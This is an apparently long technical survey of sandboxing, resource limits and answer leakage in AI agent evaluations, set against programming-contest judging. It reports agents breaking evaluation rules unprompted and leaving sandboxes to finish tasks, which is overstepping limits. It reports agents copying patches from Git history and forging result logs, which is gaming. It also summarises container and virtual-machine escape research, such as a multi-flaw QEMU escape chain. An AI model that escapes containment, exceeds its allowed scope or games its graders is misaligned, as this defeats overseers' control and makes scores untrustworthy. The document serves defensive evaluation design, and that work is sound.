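AISI's cybersecurity tests work much like a CTF, with a flag to find, a defined scope and rules about what the agent may do. Every model in its analysis broke those limits in some runs without being prompted to. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 9.1% of its 475 runs and GPT-5.4 in 14.1% of its 475. AISI regards its figures as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts.

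Disqualification works on people because they care about their reputation and want to compete again. An evaluator can give an agent's run a score of zero, but the next run normally starts without any memory of it. Developers can train models to respect rules, and the differences between models suggest to AISI that training matters a great deal. But a rule by itself does not block an action, and AISI saw cases where a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway.

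Agents may also misjudge where the limits are. Human players generally understand that they should not attack strangers' computers, and they can ask an organiser when they are unsure. In a separate test in July 2026, AISI found that agents went beyond the scope in 10 of 122 runs. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet.

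An explicit boundary can fail if the environment does not match it. OpenAI describes a CTF-style test by the company Irregular in which the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. The fictional target also shared its name with a real internet domain, so an agent that followed its instructions to attack the target could end up attacking someone else's system.

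## How well containers and virtual machines hold against capable agents

In several of the incidents above, an operator had accidentally left a way out. An agent can also escape by exploiting a flaw in the software that separates the work environment from the host. How hard this is depends mostly on how much of that software the agent can reach and how quickly the operator patches it.

### What each boundary relies on

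A plain container, whose programs use the host's kernel directly, holds only if the agent can't find an exploitable flaw in the container software or in any part of the kernel it can reach.

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, adds a second kernel. It runs as an ordinary program, receives the container's system calls and carries out most of them itself. It makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel, so an agent that takes over gVisor normally still needs another flaw to reach the host. According to Willison (2026), a software developer, Anthropic's Claude.ai uses gVisor.

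To get out of a virtual machine, an agent has to break the software that runs it. On Linux, this software usually has two parts. KVM, which is part of the host's kernel, lets the virtual machine use the processor directly. A separate program such as QEMU simulates the disk, the network card, the display and other devices. QEMU can simulate many devices, and each one adds code that an agent can attack. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud services, replaces QEMU with a much smaller program that simulates only a few devices. It runs small virtual machines called microVMs and still depends on KVM.

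A separate physical machine shares neither a kernel nor simulation software with the grading system. An agent could still attack the services the machine reaches over the network or the tools administrators use to control it. The agent might also change the firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine, and that change can survive erasing the disk.

| Boundary | What must have no exploitable flaw | Start-up and speed | Compatibility |
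|---|---|---|---|
| Plain container | Container software and the host's kernel | Usually starts in under a second and runs at full speed | Runs most Linux software, but can't use its own kernel |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor and the part of the host's kernel it uses | Starts almost as fast; calculations run at nearly full speed, but frequent system calls and file operations are slower | Some programs fail because gVisor lacks a Linux feature they need |
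| Firecracker microVM | Firecracker and KVM | Starts in about 125 milliseconds, by Amazon's figure; calculations run at nearly full speed | Has its own Linux kernel, but suits tasks that need a display or graphics processor poorly |
| Full virtual machine | QEMU or a similar program, its libraries, and KVM | Takes seconds to minutes to start and uses more memory; calculations run at nearly full speed | Runs almost any operating system |
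| Separate physical machine | Firmware, management tools and shared network services | Takes minutes or longer to reset; runs at full speed | Runs anything the hardware supports, but each parallel run needs its own machine |

A flaw in the processor could undermine any of these boundaries except the separate machine.

### Why virtual machines suit agents better than contests

Mareš and Blackham rejected virtual machines in 2012 because of their effect on timing, which matters when a contest verdict can depend on a fraction of a second.

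Processors now support virtualization better, and microVMs have cut start-up time. The tasks have changed even more. An agent may spend hours on one, so a minute starting a virtual machine makes little difference. Most agent benchmarks also score whether the tests pass and ignore small differences in speed. Timing noise still matters for tasks that reward fast code, because virtual machines on the same host compete for its processor and memory. An operator can reduce the noise by grading those tasks one at a time on a reserved host.

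Compatibility is now a bigger reason to stay with containers. Many benchmarks distribute their tasks as images for Docker, the most common container software. Houlamy and colleagues used Docker for their grading system, SplitBench, so that these images would run unchanged. They note that microVMs could replace Docker without changing the design.

### Three causes of failure

How to prevent an escape depends on its cause. With a misconfiguration, the software works as designed but the operator has granted too much access, such as control over the service that manages the host's containers. Correcting the settings fixes this. A known flaw has a published description and usually a fix, which the operator has to install. An unknown flaw has no fix yet, so the operator can only expose less code to the agent, add another layer of isolation or limit what the agent could reach after escaping.

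Misconfigurations can go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems after an operator mistakenly connected a supposedly offline test to the internet. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

### Measuring escapes from containers

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models exploit misconfigurations and known flaws. Of the 18 tasks in its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, four involve Kubernetes, eight involve the settings or software of a single container, and six involve the kernel. Each task contains a deliberate weakness for which a working exploit already exists.

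The agent gets a command line, and usually administrator rights, inside a container. It is told to escape and read a flag, but not which weakness to exploit. The container runs inside a virtual machine, and the flag is in the virtual machine's own files. An agent that escapes the container is therefore still isolated from the real host.

A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long it would take a professional experienced in container escapes, and two other experts checked the ratings. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

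- At levels 1 and 2, which would take a professional less than half an hour, the large models succeeded in most attempts. These tasks include common misconfigurations.
- At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded 40% of the time.
- At levels 4 and 5, no model succeeded.

Overall, these two models escaped in about half of their attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, escaped in 18%, and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. Many attempts cost only about a dollar. Success rates rose steadily with the token budget, so a few failed attempts with small token budgets are weak evidence that a container is safe.

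Some of the low scores may reflect unwillingness as well as inability. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of its attempts, a much lower rate than the older GPT-5's. It refused four of the 18 tasks in its first response, and in 92% of its failures it stopped before using up its budget.

Within two months, Marchand and colleagues had tested newer models with 100 million tokens per attempt, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five tries. They compare this with Opus 4.5's success in 56% of its attempts, but solving a task once in five tries is easier than solving it every time, and the newer model had 40 times the budget. Mythos Preview failed 14 times. If it made five attempts at each of the 18 tasks, it succeeded in about 84% of its attempts, still a large improvement.

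In all 14 failures, the sandbox had stopped responding, as it had in 47–65% of the other new models' failures. These agents had crashed their own sandbox with a destructive exploit, typically early in the attempt. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. A crash can also harm a grading system, since an agent that crashes the host's kernel ends every run on that host.

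Marchand and colleagues planted a weakness in every container, so the benchmark does not measure how often agents escape from a patched and carefully configured one. During development, models also found four unintended ways out. Some used default login details for the virtual machine, and one used a kernel flaw that belonged to a different task. The developers disabled password logins, replaced the default keys and removed unneeded kernel features. Operators of ordinary benchmarks probably leave default logins in place too, since even specialists in container escapes did.

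### Bounties for breaking the kernel

A patched container still depends on the kernel having no unknown flaws that an agent can reach. Google's bounty programme shows how often skilled people find such flaws. It paid researchers to break out of kCTF, the hosting system described earlier, by exploiting the Linux kernel, and they had submitted 42 exploits by June 2023 (Google, 2023). Google listed the flaws in a public spreadsheet and concluded that io_uring, a fairly new part of the kernel that speeds up input and output, was safe only for trusted components.

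Google then moved the programme to newer kernels. It offers an extra $20,000 for an exploit that uses a previously unknown flaw, and another $20,000 if the exploit works without unprivileged user namespaces, a feature that gives ordinary programs administrator-like powers within a restricted view of the system. These powers expose more kernel code, so turning the feature off leaves an agent less of the kernel to attack.

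The 42 exploits show that, even before AI agents could help much, outsiders kept finding ways through a kernel whose developers were constantly repairing it. We can't use them to estimate how likely any one attack is to succeed, because nobody knows how many researchers tried and failed.

### Escaping a virtual machine

Marchand and colleagues relied on a virtual machine to hold any agent that escaped its container. Trail of Bits, a security company, tested this kind of outer layer in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026). A researcher there gave OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber an ordinary virtual machine on a Linux computer and asked it to escape and read a flag on the host.

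After about an hour, the agent froze the host computer by exploiting a kernel flaw published a few weeks earlier. No exploit was public, so the agent had written its own. Trail of Bits counts this as the first of three escapes, although the host crashed before the agent could read the flag.

The researcher installed the latest kernel for Debian 12, an older Linux version that still receives security updates. The agent then escaped through the library that connected the virtual machine to the network. It combined two flaws that Debian's copy of the library still had. One was publicly known, and the library's developers had fixed the other without labelling it as a security problem.

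For the last round, the researcher built QEMU and the networking library from their newest source code and left out features that the virtual machine did not need. The agent worked for about 12 hours, gave up on several approaches and escaped with a chain of four flaws, three of them previously unknown. It no longer needed to use public flaws, as contest organisers had assumed an attacker would.

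Some defences worked. The agent found a flaw in the host's printing service, but AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts which files a program may open, kept it from reaching the flag that way. A flaw in QEMU's display code was useless because the virtual machine ran without a display. The researcher also tried the agent against Firecracker, where it froze the machine by exploiting kernel flaws that developers had already fixed, but did not escape. Trail of Bits thinks the agent might have escaped with more time, but considers Firecracker a substantially harder target.

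The test involved one model, one researcher and one computer, so it doesn't give a success rate. The agent ran on the host and connected to the virtual machine from there, because the researcher expected the exploit attempts to crash the virtual machine. This setup would have let the agent cheat by reading the flag directly, but the researcher accepted the risk because the final exploit could be audited.

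### Whether patching can keep up

An agent can't break a boundary that has no flaws or misconfigurations, so some security professionals conclude that operators should concentrate on finding and fixing them. AI helps with this too. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reports that the number of vulnerabilities found per kernel release rose from around 500 for version 6.9 to nearly 2,000 by version 7.2. TechSpot (2026) describes the same figures as flaws fixed per release. Linux Pro Magazine stresses that the kernel has not become worse and that many of these flaws may have been there for years. If most of them are old, the number left to find should eventually shrink.

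But a fix protects a system only after the operator installs it. Four of the seven flaws used in the Trail of Bits attacks were already public or repaired in the newest source code. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) gives another example. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the security team rebuilt a machine that agents had misused but left a weeks-old kernel flaw unpatched.

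A published fix can help an attacker by showing where the flaw was. An agent can read every change to a project's source code on the day it appears. The makers of an operating system may not realize that a change matters for security, and so have no reason to rush it to users.

Agents can also produce exploits in bulk. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* reports that OpenAI ran an automated pipeline on the Linux kernel in mid-October. In one run, the pipeline found 2,300 candidate bugs, reproduced 1,700 and wrote 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user administrator rights on a standard desktop version of Linux. Many would probably fail in a container with a strict system-call filter, which exposes less of the kernel, but an attacker could try hundreds of them and needs only one to work.

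The evidence favours the pessimists where an operator relies on a single boundary and updates it slowly. But patching still helps. Each update in the Trail of Bits test forced the agent to find new flaws, and the last escape took far more work than the first attempt. Trail of Bits therefore recommends a Linux version with rapid updates and a smaller boundary such as Firecracker. It also advises limiting how long an agent can work and starting every run in a clean environment, so the agent has less time to develop an exploit and can't build on an earlier attempt.

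### Isolation advice for Inspect

Inspect is AISI's open-source software for running evaluations. It keeps the model's control loop outside the sandbox and sends in only the commands the model issues. The operator can choose from several kinds of sandbox, including Docker containers, Kubernetes, and virtual machines on the operator's own computer or in Amazon's cloud. The Kubernetes option runs containers under gVisor by default.

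In August 2025, AISI released the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit, a collection of sandboxing plugins. Its guidance is to decide separately which tools a model may use, how strongly to isolate it from the host, and how much network access to give it. An evaluation of general knowledge may need little of all three, while a test of hacking skills needs strong isolation from the host even if the agent has no internet access.

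Marchand and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which considers a virtual machine the bare minimum and recommends a container inside it to remove unnecessary network access and other privileges. SandboxEscapeBench follows this pattern by running each container inside what AISI describes as a hardened virtual machine, so an agent has to break two different boundaries. This helps less if both layers share a weakness, such as default login details or a folder that connects the container to the host.

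### Whether agents leave when nobody asks them to

In their tests, Marchand and colleagues and Trail of Bits told the agent to escape. Most benchmark tasks do not include that instruction, but Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish an ordinary task. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how the company now tests for this behaviour before deploying a model.

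Siren gives an agent a routine software task in one of 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes. Something outside the sandbox, such as a file, a password or a simulated internet service, would make the task easier. The instructions may mention a deadline or ask for a thorough search, but they never give permission to leave the sandbox. Combining these elements produced more than 1,700 scenarios. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* that the sandboxes include Linux namespaces, Docker, gVisor and virtual machines, all inside a hardened outer sandbox that protects real systems.

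Anthropic distinguishes reaching outside, which includes failed attempts, from misaligned use, which means using outside material in a way no reasonable reading of the task allows. The newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios, but misaligned use occurred in only 0.6–1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that models were 68–96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox when their instructions named its type and listed six rules. One rule told the agent to stop and say so if the task needed something it did not have. A tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox lowered the rate by 7–33 percentage points. Removing deadlines and warnings about cost lowered it by at most six points. When Anthropic cut instructions that gave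 an agent wide powers over its computer or asked for an exhaustive search and a report on it, the rate fell by 23–26 points for five of the six models.

Anthropic then combined the rules and the reporting tool with a system that checks each command before it runs. Agents reached outside in at most 3.7% of scenarios, and misaligned use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5.

Anthropic says the rates apply only to these deliberately tempting scenarios and aren't estimates of how often agents escape in real use. The models ran without the safeguards of the released products, and the company does not fully know why the newer ones did better. It also says that the new measures can't replace correct configuration and patching. Faisal concludes that clear rules do more than any barrier, but the test can't support that conclusion because Anthropic had deliberately weakened every barrier.

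For a grading system, how often agents reach outside the sandbox matters as much as how often they misuse that access. An agent told to search thoroughly may open a folder of expected answers without realising what it is. Its score would then be unreliable, even if the agent meant no harm.

### What the operator lets through

A boundary's strength depends on whether the software blocks everything it should, but the operator decides what may cross it. If an operator shares a folder of hidden data with a virtual machine, the agent can read it without exploiting a vulnerability. In the July 2026 incident, agents left OpenAI's environment through a package service, the only outside connection they were allowed to use.

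A policy on what enters the sandbox can also protect things that the isolation mechanism might not. Willison points to a principle in Anthropic's documentation that nobody can steal a password from a sandbox if the password never enters it. Expected answers are likewise safe from an agent that takes over the whole work environment, as long as the operator keeps them somewhere else.

An agent can forge its score even behind a stronger boundary, because the test results have to cross that boundary. The SWE-bench harness, for example, reads the results from a log, and Houlamy and colleagues point out that code inside the container can write false results into it. Moving the tests to a Firecracker microVM or a separate physical machine would make the host safer, but the false log would still reach the grader.

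## Limits on time, memory, processes and disk

A program can stop a grading system from inside its sandbox by using up the machine's processor time, memory or disk space. Contest systems therefore cap all three. AI evaluations do too, but the caps can change an agent's score, sometimes by more than ten percentage points.

### What contests limit

Contest sandboxes measure time in two ways. Processor time counts only the time a program spends running on a processor. Elapsed time, or wall-clock time, runs from the program's start to its exit, including any time it spends waiting. Contests normally judge efficiency by processor time, because a program should not lose points when the operating system pauses it to run something else. But a sleeping program uses almost no processor time, so a limit on processor time alone would let it occupy the grading machine indefinitely. Isolate's manual recommends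 processor time as the main limit, with a much higher limit on elapsed time as a precaution.

Even a contest that does not grade memory use needs a memory limit. Mareš and Blackham point out that a program can make other parts of the contest system fail by exhausting the machine's memory. They also cap the number of processes, because too many can overload the kernel's scheduler.

A program can get around a maximum file size by creating many files, so organisers also need a disk quota on everything the sandbox's user account writes. Isolate's quota limits both the number of files and their total size. If the program's output goes straight to the judge instead of to a file, the judge has to stop reading at a fixed size.

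Compilation needs the same limits on time and memory, because of the attacks on compilers described earlier. It also needs a limit on disk use, because a short source file can make the compiler write an enormous output file, as Mareš shows in his survey in *Olympiads in Informatics*.

### Why limits must cover the whole group

The traditional Unix limits on memory and processor time apply to each process separately. If a program starts a copy of itself, and every process then does the same, there are 64 processes after six rounds. With a memory limit of 256 MB, they can use 16 GB together without any process exceeding its limit. That is all the memory each grading machine had at IOI 2025.

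The same problem affects time limits. A program that splits its work among four processes on four cores can do almost four seconds of computing while each process uses only one. The sandbox therefore has to add up the computing time used by all the processes.

Allowing only one process avoids both problems, but it rules out languages whose runtimes need several threads. A better solution is to use control groups, which are sets of processes that the kernel measures and limits as a unit. The sandbox places the submission's first process in a group, and all its descendants automatically join the same group. The kernel limits the group's total memory and tracks its total processor time. Mareš and Blackham's sandbox regularly checks the processor time and terminates every process in the group once the total exceeds the limit. In Isolate, the administrator has to turn control groups on. Otherwise,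 a submission allowed to start several processes gets a separate allowance for each one.

Control groups also count memory that the kernel uses on a program's behalf. Mareš calculates that a program could otherwise keep about 100 MB of data in the kernel's buffers for network connections, which traditional limits don't count. Data that the kernel swaps from memory to disk can still escape the limit, so Isolate's manual recommends turning swapping off.

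*AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of resource use in agent sandboxes, describes some newer controls on groups of processes. A soft memory limit slows a group down before it reaches the hard limit, where the kernel starts killing processes. The operator can have the kernel kill the whole group at that point, so that part of a program isn't left running. The operator can also freeze a group, or kill all its processes at once even while they are starting new ones.

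### Making timing fair

Linux used to estimate processor time by sampling. At every tick of the system clock, it attributed the whole interval since the last tick to the process running at that moment. A program that was always asleep when the tick came could run most of the time and still appear to use almost no processor time. In 2007 Linux began reading the hardware clock each time it switched between processes, and this trick stopped working.

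Even with precise accounting, the same program can take longer in one run than in another, because programs on different cores compete for access to memory and sometimes share a cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor. Mareš puts the random variation at no more than a few tens of milliseconds in most cases.

Organisers can reduce it by binding each submission to one core. Otherwise, Linux tends to move programs between cores, and a program runs more slowly until the new core's cache fills up. Binding also prevents a program from using threads to gain extra cache. Data too large for one core's cache may fit into the caches of several cores together, and Mareš roughly estimates that another core's cache is slower than the program's own but still faster than main memory. A program with several threads can therefore save time even when the contest adds up the time of all of them.

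IOI 2025's organisers also turned off three processor features on the grading machines: Turbo Boost, which temporarily raises a core's speed; Hyper-Threading, which lets two threads share a core; and frequency scaling, which adjusts the speed to the workload. IOI 2026 listed the same three.

Address-space randomization places a program's data at unpredictable addresses, which can make faulty programs behave differently from run to run. Isolate's manual recommends disabling it, and this setting is common. But randomization also makes some attacks harder, and the setting applies to the whole machine, so disabling it removes a useful defence from a host that runs capable agents.

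Some agent benchmarks must also time programs. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), agents try to make applications run faster. The grading software rebuilds the final program and times it separately from the agent's work, using the same type of processor for every run. Houlamy and colleagues left four Terminal-Bench tasks with speed targets out of SplitBench because it would have to time the candidate in an environment the candidate controls.

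### Fast code inside a slow language

Python programs usually run much more slowly than C++ programs, so some contests give them more time. Mareš shows that contestants can exploit this by hiding a compiled C++ program inside a Python submission, which then runs at C++ speed under Python's longer time limit.

Organisers can make this trick harder by reducing the maximum length of the source code or by blocking programs from running in directories the submission can write to. Mareš considers these measures incomplete because there are ways around them. He also doubts that a rule against the trick would be enough, since some variants would look innocent.

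The same is true of agents. Houlamy and colleagues told agents to pass tasks without solving them. One task was to add rolling-window statistics to a software library. The candidate forwarded the calls to pandas, another library that already calculates these statistics. The values were correct, so the judge accepted them. If the method matters, the task's author has to test for it or have someone review the code.

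### Budgets for agents

Agent runs vary widely in length. In Houlamy and colleagues' tests, the median attempt took about two and a half minutes with one model and under five with the other. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested agents on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. The median run took 4 hours and 26 minutes, and the longest took more than 53 hours.

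Processor time is a poor main limit for agents because the sandbox may be almost idle while the model generates its next step, usually on a separate server. Benchmarks therefore tend to limit elapsed time, which makes scores depend on the speed of the infrastructure. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), software downloads, slow model servers and repeated requests use up time that the agent needs to solve the problem. Tasks running on the same machine share its network connection, which slows downloads further, and they may also share its processors. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) cites an experiment in which sandboxes that shared processors ran 1.22 times slower than sandboxes with their own.

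The budget can also include tokens and money. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) gave its own system one hour and $5 per task, and gave the Codex agent the same hour but no spending cap. The comparison was still fair because no run reached $5. By contrast, a token limit lowered scores in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a language model. Of the several limits it tried on Terminal-Bench 2.0, capping the model's output at 16,000 tokens lowered the score the most. The model often used up its tokens on reasoning before it could issue a command.

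Agents also have good reasons to work in parallel. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), two agents worked together on each Terminal-Bench task in one container, and the harness did not raise the container's limits for the second agent. The machine therefore costs the same, but two agents may run out of memory where one would not.

A limit of one process is therefore impractical, and group limits matter even more than in contests. The ARC-AGI-3 study capped memory at about 5.7 GB per process to protect the host from a runaway program. This cap works against a single faulty program, but up to 18 runs shared the 64 GB host, and twelve processes at the cap would have needed more memory than it had.

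### How resource settings change scores

Anthropic reported on its engineering blog in early 2026 that infrastructure settings alone can change coding agents' scores. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* measured the effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by running models with the benchmark's usual limits and again without memory limits or agent time limits. Each score is an average of five runs.

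| Model | Score with limits | Score without limits | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1% | 80.7% | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 79.1% | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 72.4% | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

Most of the gains came from a few tasks that agents solved reliably once they had enough time. Removing the limits also moved Claude Opus 4.6 ahead of GPT-5.3 into first place, although the gap between them was within the margin of error both with and without the limits.

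Scores also vary by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, can differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Resource limits often change scores by at least as much, and repeating the runs does not average out their effect.

That experiment removed the time and memory limits together, so it can't show how much each contributed. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined time more closely on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Under the standard limits, more than half of the failed attempts had run out of time. With GPT-5.4, the Codex harness scored about 20 points higher than Terminus-2, a simpler harness from Terminal-Bench's developers. When both had up to 32 times as long, the gap closed. With GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex's advantage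 came mostly from speed, but the standard scores alone could easily suggest greater ability.

Memory and disk limits can also make a task unfair. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, and about eight of these had problems with their environment or resources. In some revised tasks, even the reference solution reached the memory or disk limit. Buchanan and colleagues raised overly tight limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and tests needed.

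For Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, the developers first ran agents with far more resources than the tasks needed, then chose limits that no longer affected the scores. Every task now allows eight hours, and the leading models rarely or never run out of time. If the developers change an agent's resources, they require new runs, because the old and new scores aren't comparable. Official leaderboard submissions to version 2.0 also had to keep the benchmark's time, processor, memory and storage limits, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026).

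Generous limits make a score a better measure of ability, but they hide differences in the resources agents use. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run of version 4.0, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Operators can publish time and token use next to the score to show these differences. Generous limits also create a security risk that is harder to avoid. In the Trail of Bits test, an agent froze its host after about an hour, so an eight-hour limit gives a capable agent plenty of time to attack the sandbox.

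### Processes the agent leaves behind

An agent may finish while programs it started are still running. One may be a server that the task asked for, but others may be forgotten test programs, or programs that keep working on the task after the deadline or change files during grading. Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs its tests in the agent's container, so all of these programs are still running when the tests begin.

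If a task's result is only a set of files, the operator can stop the whole environment before copying them. SplitBench does this, so no running process becomes part of the candidate. Houlamy and colleagues therefore had to exclude three Terminal-Bench tasks whose result was a running process. For such tasks, an operator could freeze the agent's control group while copying the files, so they don't change, and then resume the group to test the process. But any other programs left in the group would also resume and could interfere with the tests.

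### The judge needs limits too

Untrusted code can also exhaust the judge's resources through the results it returns. Houlamy and colleagues found this flaw in one of their own SplitBench tasks, where the judge decided how much memory to reserve based on a number the candidate reported. A candidate that reported a huge number could have used up the host's memory, even though the candidate ran in a separate environment with its own limits.

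An AI agent reviewing the task found the flaw before the task went into use. Houlamy and colleagues then put every judge under a memory limit. Each judge runs in its own process with a time limit, so if a candidate's output makes the judge crash or hang, the candidate fails the test and the host keeps working. SplitBench also limits the size of the output and the range of each value before the output reaches the judge.

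The tests also need their own time limit, or a candidate that never finishes could block the queue. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory systems for coding agents, allows 50 minutes for the agent's work and another 50 for checking it.

### Failed and void attempts

When a run crashes, the operator has to decide whether the agent failed or the attempt should not count. Houlamy and colleagues treat every error inside the test environment as a failure, including crashes, timeouts, running out of memory and malformed output, because the candidate controls that environment and could have caused any of them. If a crash voided the attempt, an agent with a bad solution could crash the tests to get another try. Only an infrastructure fault, such as a failure of the container software, voids an attempt, which then has no verdict and never counts as a pass.

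*Accelerate Bench* makes a similar distinction. It excludes runs interrupted by a model API failure, but if an agent runs out of memory through its own actions, the benchmark still grades the program the agent left behind. *MemDev-Bench* repeats interrupted runs with the same settings and applies this rule to every system it compares, so none gets extra chances.

Excluding ordinary timeouts from the total would inflate the score. If an agent solves 50 tasks, fails 30 and runs out of time on 20, its score is 50%, but excluding the timeouts would raise it to 62.5%. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* avoids this by scoring unfinished tasks as zero and keeping them in the total.

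It can be hard to tell whether the agent or the infrastructure caused a failure. A slow model server may use up an agent's time without producing an error, so the attempt looks like an ordinary timeout. An agent can also cause what looks like an infrastructure fault, for example by crashing the host's kernel. To tell these cases apart, the operator needs records from outside the sandbox, such as the model server's response times and the host's error log. If the same candidate keeps crashing machines that work normally for others, its code is probably the cause, and the operator should count the attempt as a failure.

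## Keeping answers and tests out of reach

A program that contains or can read the expected answers can print them without solving the problem, and the judge will accept them. Sandboxes and resource limits do little to stop this, because printing an answer takes hardly any time, memory or access. A contestant can look for hidden data only through a submitted program, but an agent can also search its work environment for hours before submitting anything.

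### How contests leak hidden data

The simplest leak is a file that the submission can read. Mareš writes in *Olympiads in Informatics* that secret inputs, and even correct outputs, have surprisingly often been readable on the grading machine's disk, usually because of a configuration mistake. Namespaces make this less likely, because organisers no longer have to remember which directories to hide.

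A compiler can leak any file it can read. The reference solution, which is the organisers' own correct program, is the easiest to steal. It is valid source code, so a submission can include it at compile time.

Process arguments, the short pieces of text that one program can pass to another when starting it, are easier to overlook. They might include a file name or a test number. Linux normally lets every user of the machine see these arguments, so a submission could read the test number and print an answer prepared for that test. Mareš recommends passing such information in environment variables, which other users can't normally read. A process namespace also helps by hiding the programs outside the sandbox. Isolate hides even the process that manages the sandbox, because its arguments include the sandbox's settings.

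### How much feedback can reveal

Many contests report how a submission did on each test so that contestants can fix their mistakes. A program can abuse this by reading a hidden input and encoding information about it in the amount of memory or time it uses. The contestant then decodes that information from the figures in the report.

Mareš estimates how much information can leak this way. His example has 10 tests, a 256 MB memory limit and a 5-second time limit, and the report gives the memory and time used on each test.

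- **Memory:** The program can use any whole number of megabytes from 1 to 256. That makes 256 possible values, or 8 bits.
- **Time:** The program runs for a multiple of 100 milliseconds, from 0.1 to 4.9 seconds, so that random variation doesn't blur the values. That makes 49 distinguishable values, enough for 5 bits.

Each test therefore carries 13 bits, and each submission carries 130. IOI (2024) allowed up to 50 submissions per task, so feedback like Mareš's example could leak at most 6,500 bits per task, or about 812 bytes. Mareš's example is invented, so this figure doesn't measure what the 2024 olympiad leaked.

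A large input might contain 100,000 numbers of up to a billion, which take about 30 bits each, or 3 million bits in total. At that size, 6,500 bits would cover only 216 of the numbers. But a contestant could still learn the size and other basic properties of each input, and write special cases for them. Mareš also advises against tasks whose inputs have very little variety, since a few bits may be enough to identify one.

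Each submission can leak more information about the tests, which is one reason to limit the number of submissions. Organisers can also report less about each one. Mareš suggests giving only the highest time and memory use across all tests and the number of tests that received each verdict. The time and memory figures would then reveal up to 13 bits per submission instead of 130. The verdict counts would add about 8 bits, because there are 286 ways to divide 10 tests among four verdicts. Fifty submissions could therefore reveal up to roughly 1,050 bits. Reporting less would also make it harder for honest contestants to work out which test they failed.

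Agent benchmarks usually grade a submission once, after the agent has stopped, so the agent gets no feedback to exploit. But a developer can still overfit to the hidden tests by submitting many versions of an agent and keeping the one with the best score.

### Fixes left in the repository's history

Most software projects use Git, which records every change to the code. A copy of a project normally includes this whole history. SWE-bench resets a project's files to their state before the repair, but its older container images still contained later changes, including the reference patch that made the repair. An agent could find this patch with ordinary Git commands.

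IQuest-Coder-V1, an open-source coding model, initially scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified with help from this leak. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying patches from the history. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the developer had used outdated images, and the model scored 76.2% when re-evaluated in the official environment.

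SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later commits from their images, and they cleaned the images further in early 2026, but this doesn't fix copies that other people already have. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding company Cursor, notes that Cursor's own images predated the fix. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the solution to a SWE-bench Verified task in the commit history and reproduced it, including the explanatory comments.

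*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that all four agentic benchmarks it used leaked solutions to some degree, through Git history or web search. The models' developers cleaned the affected images and offered the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* tested the Git history leak on SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench with longer tasks, by telling four Qwen models to consult the history before editing any file. All four scored lower once the later commits were removed.

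Operators clean the history in different ways. Epoch AI removes everything after the date of the original issue, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, so the agent keeps the older history that a real developer would have. Jain deletes the whole history, starts a new one with a single entry, and restores the original only for scoring. Jain's method is safer because it leaves no forgotten branches, but the agent can no longer look up why someone wrote a piece of code.

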